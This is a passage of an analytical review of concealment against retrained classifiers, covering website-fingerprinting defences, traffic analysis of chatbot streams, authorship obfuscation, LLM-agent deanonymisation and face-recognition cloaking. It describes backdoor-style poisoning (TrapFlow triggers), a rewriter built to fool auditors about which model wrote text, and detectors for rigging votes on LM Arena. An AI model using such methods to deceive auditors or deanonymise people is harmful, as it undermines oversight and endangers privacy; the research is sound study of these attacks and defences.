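This is a real improvement on 97%, and it held up under retraining that completely defeated the Carlini–Wagner method. But it is still far from concealment, because with 95 sites, an attacker who is right 58% of the time does about 55 times better than chance. For someone who could be arrested for visiting a particular site, a 58% risk of identification is probably not much more acceptable than 97%.

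The last column reports top-2 accuracy, which counts the attacker as right if the true site is among the classifier's two most likely answers. Rahman and colleagues argue for reporting it because an attacker may know the user's language or interests and can often rule out one of two candidates. It also exposes defences that only confuse sites in pairs, such as Walkie-Talkie. DF's accuracy against Walkie-Talkie rises from 40% for top-1 to 97% for top-2. Mockingbird does better on this measure, but in full-duplex traffic the attacker's top-10 accuracy was still 87% to 92%, compared with about 10.5% for ten random guesses among the 95 sites.

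Short lists become more informative if the user keeps returning to the same site. Rahman and colleagues simulated five visits and kept only the sites that appeared in the top ten every time. In full-duplex traffic, this left only the correct site in 27% of cases with familiar targets and 36% with unfamiliar ones. However, it eliminated the correct site in 51% of cases with familiar targets and 20% with unfamiliar ones.

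Random targets were not enough by themselves. When the researchers kept the changing targets but used the Carlini–Wagner method to move traces towards them, retrained DF reached 65% accuracy at 70% overhead. The same attack reached 38% to 41% against half-duplex Mockingbird. This supports their view that the detector's gradient made the padding learnable, although the two methods also differ in how they spread padding over bursts.

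These tests cover one round of defence and retraining. The attacker knew the algorithm and could run it but could not predict its random choices. Nobody then redesigned the defence against the retrained classifier or looked for features that Mockingbird leaves intact.

Mockingbird also needs the whole sequence of bursts before the page has loaded. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Tor could distribute recent recordings of popular sites so that each user's computer could prepare padding in advance. Shan and colleagues tested something close to this on ten sites and found that padding calculated for one visit protected another visit to the same site only 18% of the time. Their test reused the padding itself, whereas Rahman and colleagues propose shaping live traffic to fit a prepared pattern, so their method may work more often than that.

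### Keeping a secret from the attacker

Mockingbird generates new randomness at every visit, so an attacker who runs the software often enough gets a representative sample of it. Two other defences give each user a lasting secret, so the attacker's copy of the software pads traffic differently from the user's.

The formula for best achievable accuracy shows what a secret can do. Take two equally likely sites, and let p_k and q_k be the distributions of their traffic under secret k. An attacker who knows k can reach (1 + TV(p_k, q_k))/2 on a single visit. One who doesn't know it has to work with the averages over all secrets, p̄ and q̄, and can reach only (1 + TV(p̄, q̄))/2. Averaging can cancel differences between the sites but cannot create any, so

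TV(p̄, q̄) ≤ average over k of TV(p_k, q_k)

The secret can help the defender by at most the gap between the two sides. A test of such a defence would therefore probably do better to train the attacker on many secrets, which approximates the averages, because training on one wrong secret reveals little about them.

In *AWA*, Sadeghzadeh, Tajali and Jalili (2020) pair websites at random and train a padding generator for each site. A discriminator, much like the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, is trained to tell the padded traffic of the two sites apart, and the generators learn to bring its output to 50%. The generators also learn to lower a surrogate classifier's score for the true site and to keep the overhead within a set range. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues concede that paired sites remain distinguishable at any practical overhead. If everyone used the same generators, an attacker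 could succeed by retraining on the padded traffic.

AWA trains several complete sets of generators, each with its own secret random pairing, starting weights and order of training data. The attacker knows how AWA works and can run it, but doesn't know which set the user has. In the universal version, the padding doesn't depend on the page load in progress, so a user can apply it live. The non-universal version first needs a recording of the whole page load.

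With 94 sites and DF as the attack, a classifier trained on one set and tested on another was right 19.5% of the time against universal AWA, at 22% overhead, and 31.9% of the time against the non-universal version, at 26% overhead. Both accuracy figures are lower than Mockingbird's, with less than half the overhead. But when the attacker trained on four sets, none of them the user's, accuracy against universal AWA rose to 63% at the same 22% overhead. Raising the overhead to 63% only reduced accuracy to 49.1%. In the same test, accuracy against the non-universal version was much lower, at 25.9% with 64% overhead, but that version, like Mockingbird, requires observing the page load in advance.

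The rise from 19.5% to 63% suggests that most of universal AWA's apparent strength came from testing against an attacker who had prepared for one wrong set. Even four sets are very few, since a service that gives generators to the public would presumably give them to attackers too. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran only one round, with five sets for each experiment, so it is unclear how accuracy would change with fifty. When the attacker happened to have the user's own set, accuracy was high. They argue that the attacker could not know this without labels for the user's traffic, but that makes the attacker less confident without protecting the user who has been identified.

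Dolos, the defence that Shan and colleagues designed, has far more possible secrets. A user's computer derives one from a private key, a number that changes over time and, optionally, the site's identity. To protect visits to site W, it uses the secret to pick a target site T from a pool of 400,000, favouring sites whose traffic looks very different from W's. It then calculates a patch, a sequence of dummy packets that moves W's traffic towards T's:

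p = argmin E[D(Φ(x with p inserted), Φ(x′))], subject to a limit on the length of p

Here, x is a recording of W, x′ is a recording of T, Φ is the list of features that a surrogate network extracts, and D is the distance between two feature lists. The computer prepares the patch before the visit. During the page load, Dolos inserts the patch in short pieces at random positions and reverses the direction of a fifth of the dummy packets.

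The attacker has Dolos's source code and retrains on defended traffic generated with other secrets, but doesn't know the user's secret. With Dolos at 30% overhead, every attack still misidentified the site at least 94.4% of the time, on sets of 95 and 900 sites. This held whether or not Dolos's surrogate network had the same design and training data as the attacker's network. Training on traffic from many secrets was the strongest countermeasure and reduced protection to 87%. The attacker was then right 13% of the time, over 100 times the 0.11% expected from guessing among 900 sites.

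Shan and colleagues tested whether the same patch kept working over time by training new classifiers on defended traffic from 200 sites, collected at intervals up to 42 days after they prepared the patch. Protection stayed above 93%. This is useful evidence that a patch keeps working as websites change, but it doesn't test successive rounds of retraining, because the defence never changed and no attacker built on an earlier attacker's work. Dolos, like AWA, had one round of retraining.

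An attacker who has 100 recordings of one user visiting one site can try to extract the patch by looking for packet sequences that appear in all of them. In tests, this worked 92% of the time without the random reversals, but 5% of the time when a fifth of the dummy packets were reversed, because the patch then resembled sequences common in ordinary traffic.

Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can separate defended recordings of different sites but cannot tell which site each one comes from. If the attacker learned from another source which site the user was visiting on a few occasions, those recordings could serve as labelled examples for the rest. Replacing the secret regularly limits the damage. The protection Dolos offers therefore depends on how often secrets change and how rarely labels leak, and the accuracy figures measure neither.

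### Turning retraining against the attacker

Every defence so far is designed to withstand retraining. *TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make retraining backfire. Its method comes from backdoor attacks on neural networks, in which someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the trained network responds to it in a way they chose.

The defender picks one page as the decoy and adds a trigger to its traffic at Tor's last relay, the only relay where the destination is visible. The trigger is up to 20,000 dummy incoming cells in seven bursts. An attacker who records the decoy page labels it correctly, but a classifier trained on those recordings learns to associate the trigger with that page. The defender then adds the same trigger to visits to other pages, and the classifier labels those as the decoy too.

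The main test targeted RF, a 2023 attack that counts packets in each direction within short time slots. On 95 sites, RF was 99% accurate without a defence. Without retraining, it was 17% accurate on traffic with triggers. After training on the planted data, it was about 5% accurate, with the defence adding 74% overhead. Retraining therefore made the attacker worse off, whereas it had helped the attacker against the Carlini–Wagner padding. In a trial on the real Tor network with 100 sites, RF's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%, though TrapFlow roughly doubled the traffic.

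TrapFlow leaves every real packet in place and in order, and a retrained classifier stays close to chance because its training data were misleading. Its low accuracy is therefore not better evidence of concealment than a frozen classifier's, though it normally would be. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning the attacker's classifiers on a small amount of clean traffic, which raised accuracy to between 21% and 29%, depending on the classifier. After they redesigned the trigger to resemble the decoy page's own traffic, the same fine-tuning reached less than 10%.

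It is harder to say what the attacker doesn't know about TrapFlow than about AWA or Dolos. In the training set Liang and colleagues describe, only the decoy page's recordings contain triggers, and these recordings make up about 1% of the data, roughly one page's share. But once the defence is in use, it adds triggers to visits to every protected page, and the last relay can't distinguish an attacker's visits from anyone else's. An attacker who then collected new data would get correctly labelled recordings of all the protected pages, with triggers in them. Triggers would no longer indicate the decoy page, so a network trained on this data would probably learn to ignore them.

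Liang and colleagues argue that repeated retraining would only strengthen the false association. That seems right if the attacker keeps collecting triggers only from the decoy page, but not if triggers appear in traffic from every page. The four adaptive attackers they test remove cells at random, filter out unusual recordings, train for longer or fine-tune on clean traffic. None trains on triggered traffic from every page, though that would be the most natural approach for an attacker with a copy of Tor. The experiments cover one round plus the repair to the trigger, so TrapFlow hasn't yet undergone the test that defeated the Carlini–Wagner padding.

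### Newer classifiers and other traffic

Older defences give another reason for caution about all these figures. When Liang and colleagues trained six attacks on WTF-PAD traffic, accuracy ranged from 94.8% to 98.3%. RF scored highest, less than a percentage point below its accuracy with no defence. Other defences that had looked strong against DF did much worse against RF. TrafficSliver, which splits a user's traffic over several routes so that an eavesdropper on one sees only part of it, held DF to 14.7% accuracy but RF to only 71%. RegulaTor, which sends packets in surges that tail off in a standard way, held DF to 22.5% and RF to 62.5%. All of these networks had trained on defended traffic, so the difference came from the kind of classifier, not from outdated training data.

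Deng and colleagues tested 11 attacks in 2025 on a mixture of defences. They took about 1,000 recordings from each of 95 sites and protected each recording with WTF-PAD, Walkie-Talkie or FRONT, a defence that concentrates its dummy packets near the start of a page load. They don't spell out the training procedure, but accuracy this high implies that the classifiers had trained on defended traffic:

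| Attack | Accuracy on mixed defences |
|---|---|
| RF | 95.8% |
| ARES | 95.3% |
| Holmes | 94.6% |
| Var-CNN | 90.1% |
| DF | 70.4% |
| AWF | 32.0% |

The top attacks combine packets over fixed time windows, while AWF and DF use only the order of incoming and outgoing packets. Dummy packets disrupt that order far more than they disrupt timing. Mixing three defences therefore gave little protection, even though the attacker couldn't know which defence a recording would have.

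This matters for AWA and Dolos because their designers tested them only on packet directions. Shan and colleagues expected they could extend Dolos to attacks that use timing, but had not done so. RF's results against TrafficSliver and RegulaTor suggest that a defence's score against DF may not hold against other attacks. A secret also doesn't protect features that the padding leaves unchanged. AWA and Dolos might still do well against RF, since both change the number of packets as well as their order, but neither paper shows whether they do.

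Deng and colleagues also tested an attacker who never retrains. They trained classifiers on undefended traffic from 102 sites and tested them on traffic collected at later dates, over a period from March 2024 to July 2025. The best frozen classifier, again RF, was 69.1% accurate, and DF was 52.5% accurate. Because the traffic was undefended, the losses came only from changes in websites and the network. An attacker therefore has to retrain regularly even if no user adopts a defence. TrapFlow relies on this, because the attacker can't avoid collecting new data. Routine retraining will also defeat a defence that works only against frozen classifiers, even if the attacker never notices the defence.

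The same kind of eavesdropping works on conversations with chatbots. A service that streams a language model's answer sends packets in a pattern that depends on the model and the request. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten openly available models running on their own server. They sent each of 60 prompts to each model 100 times. A classifier trained on the size, timing and direction of the packets identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, where chance is 10%. It also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as code generation or summarising, 76.7% of the time, where chance is about 17%. The second result is weaker evidence about prompts in general, because each category had only ten. Commercial services may also send answers in pieces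 of different size or timing, so neither result necessarily applies to them.

The researchers varied the wording of prompts, the randomness of the models' answers and the number of candidate models. Rewording weakened the signs of which model was answering but did not remove them. These variations occur in ordinary use, so the figures describe a classifier at the start of the loop, before any evasion or retraining. Padding would be an obvious first defence for chatbot traffic, and WTF-PAD's history is a good reason to test it from the beginning against classifiers trained on padded traffic.

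## Disguising who wrote a text

In this section, the defender is an author who publishes anonymously. The author can't hide the words of the text the way encryption hides the words of a web page from an eavesdropper. Stylometry measures how people's writing differs, and authorship attribution uses those measurements to work out who wrote a text. Whistleblowers, activists and journalists have particular reason to worry about attribution.

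### Measuring style

A stylometric classifier first turns a text into a list of numbers. One widely used list, Writeprints-Static, has 555, including the total number of words, how often each letter and punctuation mark appears, the mix of parts of speech, and the share of function words such as "by", "that" and "was". Function words are useful because authors need them whatever the topic and rarely think about them. The attacker collects texts by each candidate author, computes the numbers and trains an ordinary classifier on them. Zhai and colleagues used a random forest, in this case 50 decision trees that vote on the answer, and assumed that the true author was one of the candidates.

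### Fixed rules and guided search

Disguising one's writing style by hand is hard work, so researchers have built programs to do it. DS-PAN, from 2017, simplifies sentences by fixed rules and doesn't use a classifier. It expands or creates contractions such as "I'm", substitutes synonyms, and deletes discourse markers such as "moreover" and any text in parentheses.

Mutant-X, from 2019, searches for a disguise that beats a particular surrogate classifier:

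1. Make several copies of the text, each with a few words replaced by words of similar meaning.
2. Run the surrogate on each copy to get the probability it gives the true author, and measure how close the copy's meaning is to the original's.
3. Keep the copies with the best combined score and alter them again.
4. Stop when the surrogate picks a different author or the allotted repetitions run out.

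Neither program rewrites text well. DS-PAN changed "What was the first print run?" to "What was the first print running?", and Mutant-X changed it to "What was the ane print run?" DS-PAN averaged 0.38 and Mutant-X 0.46 on METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a text matches its original.

### One round with fifteen bloggers

Zhai and colleagues took 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers and used 80 for training and 20 for testing. A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time. They trained five classifiers on different mixtures of original and disguised posts, then tested each one on all three kinds of post:

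| Classifier trained on | Undisguised posts | DS-PAN posts | Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| DS-PAN and Mutant-X | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Originals, DS-PAN and Mutant-X | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

The first row shows the results for an attacker who doesn't know about the disguise and uses a frozen classifier. Even this attacker names the right author almost half the time, about seven times as often as by guessing. Against this classifier, Mutant-X looks like the better program.

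Retraining on the right program reverses that ranking. It recovers 31.4 of the 32.4 points that the attacker lost to Mutant-X, but only 17.9 of the 26 points lost to DS-PAN. Zhai and colleagues suggest that DS-PAN resists retraining better because it makes more and larger changes, which would also explain its lower METEOR score. The kind of change probably matters too. If a rule deletes every discourse marker, neither author A nor author B from the toy example has any "moreover" left, and retraining cannot recover the difference between them. A fixed public rule can therefore remove information if it makes different texts the same.

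The frozen test was also unusually easy for Mutant-X, because its surrogate was the same kind of classifier as the attacker's, with the same features and access to the same training posts. Its changes got many posts past that classifier but left them close to the originals. A classifier trained only on Mutant-X posts does nearly as well on undisguised posts (72.0%, third row) as one trained on originals, which fits this explanation.

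Zhai and colleagues conclude that attackers who train for the wrong disguising program still do at least as well as those who never retrain. That is true of Mutant-X posts, where training on DS-PAN raises accuracy from 44.3% to 57.3%, and of the average over the two wrong guesses, 52.9%. But a classifier trained on Mutant-X is right about only 48.5% of DS-PAN posts, compared with 50.7% for the frozen classifier. The difference is about seven posts out of 300, well within sampling error, so it isn't good evidence that the wrong training does harm. It does mean that the experiment doesn't support the claim that such training always helps.

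The same comparison affects their account of why retraining works. They separate the benefit of training on noisy text of any kind from the benefit of knowing the program. For Mutant-X posts, training on noisy text adds 13 points and knowing the program adds another 18. For DS-PAN posts, the whole gain comes from knowing the program, and noisy text adds nothing.

An attacker who doesn't know whether a post is disguised can train on everything, as in the last row. Compared with the frozen classifier, this loses 10.4 points on undisguised posts and gains an average of 17.5 on disguised ones. It therefore does better overall once more than about 37% of the posts are disguised, if the two programs are equally common. Some of the loss may come from the experiment's design, because Zhai and colleagues kept the training set at 1,200 posts, which left fewer examples of each kind in a mixture. The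 attacker may also be able to avoid most of the loss. Some of the same researchers found earlier that a classifier can usually distinguish disguised text from undisguised text, so the attacker could keep the original classifier for undisguised posts and use a retrained one for the rest.

Accuracy varied widely between bloggers. On DS-PAN posts, even the frozen classifier identified one blogger every time. Another was identified at most 35% of the time, however the classifier was trained. For a third blogger, accuracy rose from 45% to 80% once the attacker had trained on DS-PAN. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test posts per blogger, but someone with a very distinctive style might get no protection from a program that works reasonably well on average.

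Zhai and colleagues stopped after one round. They didn't test the obvious next step, which would be to run Mutant-X again with the retrained classifier as its surrogate. Mutant-X would need no redesign, since it uses only the classifier's outputs.

### How much depends on the surrogate

In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) ran Mutant-X with three different surrogates and tested its output on 11 classifiers. They used essay passages of about 500 words by 45 authors, whom they put in groups of five, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

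Two of the surrogates were a random forest and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates authors with flat boundaries. The third was an ensemble of ten linear SVMs that each saw 30 randomly chosen features and voted on the author. The table gives the share of disguised passages that some of the 11 classifiers got wrong, so higher numbers are better for the author:

| Surrogate | Linear SVM | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Average of all 11 |
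|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 93.7% | 1.6% | 18.5% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 18.3% |
| Random forest | 26.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 18.4% | 5.8% | 21.7% |
| Ensemble | 61.0% | 18.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 15.8% | 38.0% |

When Mutant-X used the SVM as its surrogate, its disguise fooled that SVM almost every time but the random forest almost never. A different SVM, with curved boundaries and other features, got only 5% wrong. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to classifiers relying on different features. Their SVM's five most important features were all function words, such as "by" and "and", while the random forest's top five included the frequency of the letter "a" and of the digit 1. Mutant-X changes the features its surrogate relies on and may leave others unchanged.

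The ensemble did better because its members had to use many different features. Without the classifier that matches the surrogate in each row, the averages are about 11% for the SVM, 21% for the random forest and 35% for the ensemble. The other classifiers were still right about most of the passages. But the ensemble's text was somewhat less faithful, with a METEOR score of 0.36 compared with 0.40 and 0.42.

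None of these experiments tests a classifier retrained on disguised text, as a round would require. Haroon and colleagues call their random forest "retrained", but they mean that they grew new forests from different random starts on undisguised text. Even with that small change, disguises found by searching against one forest fooled new ones only 28.2% of the time. They also argue that the random choice of features would make it hard for an attacker to train on disguised text. An attacker with the program could draw many random ensembles and train on the output of all of them, much as attackers did with the secret padding generators of AWA, the website fingerprinting defence. How well that would work on text is an open question.

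### Rewriting with a language model

Language models can restructure a whole text and still produce fluent sentences, which neither DS-PAN nor Mutant-X can do. They can also attribute texts to authors. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that uses GPT-4.1 for both tasks. The agent measures features of a news article, such as average sentence length and the share of distinct words, and gives GPT-4.1 the measurements and a profile of each candidate author. GPT-4.1 then judges whether the candidate matches. To disguise the author, the agent lists the features that identified them and turns the list into instructions for rewriting the article.

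In a targeted test, half the articles were by one known author, and the agent had to pick them out. In an open-world test, it had to name the author without a list of candidates, and it succeeded if the right name was among its top three guesses.

| Disguise | Targeted test (F1) | Open-world test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

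An F1 score of 0.561 doesn't show that the agent's performance is nearly random, though Zhang and Zhang describe it that way. F1 combines precision (the share of the agent's identifications that are right) with recall (the share of the author's articles it finds). Coin flips would score 0.5, but an agent that finds only 40% of the author's articles and is right in 95% of its identifications would also score 0.56, and an author would have good reason to fear it.

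The attacker in this test was not retrained. The same agent guided the rewriting and then tried to attribute the rewritten text, using author profiles built from undisguised articles. This is close to the case in Haroon and colleagues' table that most favours the defender, where the surrogate and the attacker's classifier are the same. A determined attacker could put each candidate's known articles through the same rewriting process and build new profiles from the results.

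People who rewrite a text sometimes want to keep part of its style. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote students' forum posts so that researchers could use them without learning who wrote them. The posts are useful partly because they sound like students. For each post, a language model received a summary of the content, a template of the structure and sample posts in a similar style. It wrote five versions from samples by different groups of students, and their program kept the one closest in style to the average of the five.

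The strongest attacker was LUAR, a neural network trained to recognise texts by the same author. It ranked 6,231 students at one university by how closely their original posts resembled the rewritten one. Li and colleagues scored it by averaging one divided by the true author's rank, then comparing that average with chance. Rewriting reduced the score from 70 times chance to 35. If chance means putting the students in random order, the average fell from about 0.105 to 0.053, so LUAR could have ranked the right student first for at most about 5% of the rewritten posts. Simply having a language model paraphrase the posts lowered the score further, to 21 times chance, but the result sounded much less like student writing.

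LUAR was not retrained on rewritten posts either. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler stylometric classifier, which learned from differences between texts, but they don't make clear whether its training data included rewrites. Its score at the same university started low and hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.9 times chance. An attacker could therefore achieve at least the 35 times chance, and retraining might raise it.

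### Making one model's text look like another's

Language models have recognisable styles, so a detector can try to identify which model wrote a text, rather than whether a human or a machine did. In *LM Arena*, a public ranking, people vote between answers from two unnamed models. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a detector to pick out a chosen model's answer. On prompts from the site, it was right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance, but no one had tried to disguise the answers. Someone with such a detector could vote for a favoured model even though the answers are unlabelled.

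Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, tested a more ambitious disguise, a program called ForgePrint that tries to make a classifier attribute text to a particular other model. A company might want this if it sold access to an expensive model but secretly supplied a cheap one. The defender would then be the auditor running the classifier.

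The researchers had versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents, so that only the writing would differ. Classifiers identified the model 85.9% of the time, where chance is 25%. To build ForgePrint, the researchers had a large language model rewrite each summary several times, following instructions for making one model's text resemble another's. One instruction for making GPT's text resemble Gemini's was to split long sentences. They scored the rewrites with a surrogate classifier and trained a much smaller model to imitate the best ones. Further training rewarded the small model for keeping the facts right and for making the surrogate more likely to attribute the text to the target model.

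The small model never had access to the classifiers used in the final test, which were trained on different documents. Those classifiers still attributed its rewrites to the intended model 60.8% of the time across four kinds of document, and 70.2% of the time for news. They attributed only 14.3% to the model that wrote the original summary, well below the 25% expected by chance with four models. Ruling out the model they name helps very little, however, because a random choice among the other three would be right only 29% of the time.

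Yuan and colleagues didn't retrain the classifiers on rewritten text, which they list as a limitation. They did try a smaller change, giving the classifiers a fifth class of ordinary summaries by the open model Gemma. A larger version of ForgePrint had reached its target 62.8% of the time when the fifth class was human writing, but only 19% with Gemma as an option. The classifiers now assigned most of its rewrites to Gemma. A class for Qwen, another open model, had a similar effect, so the rewrites seem to have had something in common with open models in general.

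The researchers then trained the rewriter further, adding summaries by Gemma to the original set. Its success rate against the classifiers with the Gemma class rose to 69.3%. Of these text experiments, this comes closest to a second exchange between the two sides, and the concealing side came out ahead. But the auditor had only added a class, and would learn more about the traces rewriting leaves by training on ForgePrint's output, labelled with the true source.

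### What the content gives away

A rewriting program has to keep the meaning of the text, and the meaning can identify the author too. Write s for the style of a text and c for its content, and let p(s, c) and q(s, c) be the probabilities of each combination for authors A and B. An attacker who ignores style has only p(c) and q(c), the same probabilities added up over all styles. As with the average over secrets in website fingerprinting, adding up can't increase the total variation distance:

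½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)| ≤ ½ Σ |p(s, c) − q(s, c)|

Suppose author A mentions beekeeping in 60% of texts and author B in 10%. The distance between their contents is at least 0.5, so an attacker can reach 75% accuracy even if a program gives both authors an identical style. This result doesn't depend on retraining, because a faithful program leaves the content unchanged.

Li and colleagues' experiment shows this with real posts. In a harder version of their test, the attacker had to choose among students with similar styles. They compared LUAR with a program that matches texts by meaning. The scores are again multiples of chance:

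| Posts | LUAR, before and after rewriting | Matching by meaning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| University forum | 8.8, 5.6 | 6.5, 5.9 |
| Stanford online courses | 13.3, 8.5 | 9.5, 9.2 |
| Stack Exchange | 12.5, 7.3 | 14.9, 14.2 |

Rewriting reduced LUAR's score by more than a third in every case, but had little effect on matching by meaning. Matching by meaning works partly by identifying which course a student is taking. After rewriting, meaning was almost twice as useful as style on Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site.

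Facts about a person are more revealing than topics. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the users, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt. They named the wrong person for 25 users and gave no answer for the rest. The researchers could check the answers because all of these users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who do that are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

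They also tried the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which the publisher had partly redacted to protect the participants. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the exact number is uncertain. Redaction removes the most obvious identifiers, but a description of an unusual research project can be enough to find the published paper.

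For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues used a fixed sequence of steps. One language model summarised everything an account had posted as a short profile. A search program found the 100 most similar profiles, a second model picked the most likely match, and a third checked it and gave a confidence score. The researchers used this method to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the reported matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the owners. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

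The first of these steps discards most of the author's wording. A summary may mention how someone writes, but it consists mainly of jobs, places, interests and experiences. If a disguise program preserves those details, the attacker should get much the same summary, even without knowing that the program exists. This is an inference, because Lermen and colleagues didn't run their method on rewritten posts, but the results for matching by meaning support it.

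To protect themselves, writers would have to omit or change facts, and a few facts can be enough to identify them. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two accounts and reduced both to film reviews. With 90% of reported matches correct, they linked the accounts of 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Each new post can give an attacker more information, even if a program has disguised its style perfectly.

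## Altering photographs to defeat face recognition

A face identifies a person for longer than most of the facts that identify an anonymous writer. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, that most people have the same face for their whole adult life. They also describe Clearview AI, a company that built a recogniser from more than three billion photographs it had collected online. In this section, the defender is the person in the photographs, who tries to conceal their identity while the recogniser's owner tries to classify them.

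A modern recogniser has two main parts. The feature extractor is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person should give similar lists. The gallery is a collection of photographs with names attached. To identify someone in a new photograph, the recogniser computes the photograph's list and returns the name attached to the gallery photograph with the closest list. Many owners buy or download an extractor instead of training one, so they can replace it and recompute the gallery's lists without collecting new photographs.

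### Cloaking photographs before posting them

Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs that are likely to end up in a face recogniser's gallery, the labelled photographs it compares new faces with. Suppose an extractor reduces each face to one number, with Alice's photographs near 10 and Bob's near 14. Before posting her photographs, Alice uses a tool that changes them slightly but moves their number to about 40. The recogniser's owner files them under her name. When a street camera later records Alice, her unaltered face comes out at 11, so the recogniser names Bob, whose number is 3 away, instead of Alice, whose filed photographs are 29 away.

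Other tools alter the picture to be recognised, for example with printed glasses or make-up, so that a recogniser built from ordinary photographs fails on it. Users of Fawkes and LowKey can't control what a street camera records, so they need a recogniser built from altered photographs to fail on unaltered ones.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call the alteration a cloak. Their program draws some people at random from a public collection and picks as its target the one whose features differ most from the user's. For each of the user's photographs x, it takes a photograph x_T of the target and searches for the cloak δ that minimises

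D(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is the list of features from a surrogate extractor, D is the distance between two lists, |δ| measures how visible the change is, and ρ is the limit on visibility.

Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, meaning that the recogniser misidentified at least 95% of the user's unaltered photographs. This held when the recogniser used a different feature extractor from the surrogate used to cloak the photographs, provided that the surrogate had gone through adversarial training. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one of the researchers to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. None of the services then recognised that person in any of 32 unaltered photographs. With a surrogate that had not gone through adversarial training, protection was still 100% at Microsoft but only 34% at Amazon and zero at Face++.

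The paper also reports that protection fell to 64% against an extractor with much more adversarial training than the surrogate, though a more visible cloak restored it to 100%. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs in the training data were uncloaked.

LowKey, which Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) designed, has no target person. It moves a photograph's features as far as it can from where they started, in four surrogate extractors at once, with a penalty for visible changes. It does the same for a blurred copy, so that an owner can't remove the cloak by blurring. The researchers cloaked the gallery photographs of 100 of the 530 celebrities in a collection called FaceScrub and measured how often two commercial services recognised them in new photographs:

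| Gallery photographs | Amazon Rekognition | Microsoft Azure Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 0.1% |

These results for Fawkes are far worse than the ones its designers reported, and the reason isn't clear. Shan and colleagues tested the services on only one person, and Microsoft may also have changed its recogniser. In a student project, Janssen and Carton (2021) found that none of Fawkes's settings worked in a test on Azure in January 2021. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team reported in early 2021 that Azure showed signs of adversarial training against their tool, and they released a fix. The fix could protect only photographs that users hadn't yet posted.

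### A game in rounds

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this problem defeats every tool of this kind. They follow research on data poisoning (corrupting data that someone else will train on) in calling the user the attacker and the recogniser's owner the defender, although they acknowledge that the owner invades the user's privacy.

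They describe two games. In the static game, which has one exchange, the user alters a set of labelled photographs and hands them over, and the owner trains a recogniser on them. The user wins if the alterations were small enough and the recogniser misidentifies a new, unaltered photograph. Fawkes's and LowKey's designers mostly tested their tools this way.

In each round of the dynamic game, the user posts new photographs, altered with whatever tool is then available, and the owner can train on everything collected so far. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change photographs that the owner already has. Suppose that in round 5 the owner finds a training method that withstands the cloaks from round 2. The owner can then train on the round 2 photographs alone, so a better cloak in round 6 won't protect the user.

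To stay hidden, the user therefore needs every cloak to defeat every later training method for as long as her face remains recognisable. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a recogniser trained on photographs of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. Shan and colleagues had expected cloaks to improve along with commercial recognisers. They may be right, but better cloaks for new photographs don't protect the old ones.

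I think the owner has another advantage, which the games don't spell out. Like other small adversarial changes, a cloak leaves the face recognisable to friends, so it can't lower the best achievable accuracy below what people manage by eye. (Methods such as k-Same, which do limit every classifier, make the face unrecognisable to friends too.)

### Training on the tools' own output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested their argument on FaceScrub. They chose one celebrity at a time as the user and cloaked 70% of that person's photographs, which went into the gallery with everyone else's unaltered ones. They then tested whether the recogniser could identify the user in the user's remaining photographs, which were also unaltered. Across 20 users, a recogniser with the WebFace extractor was wrong 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the cloaking tool, compared with 8% for people who had cloaked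 nothing.

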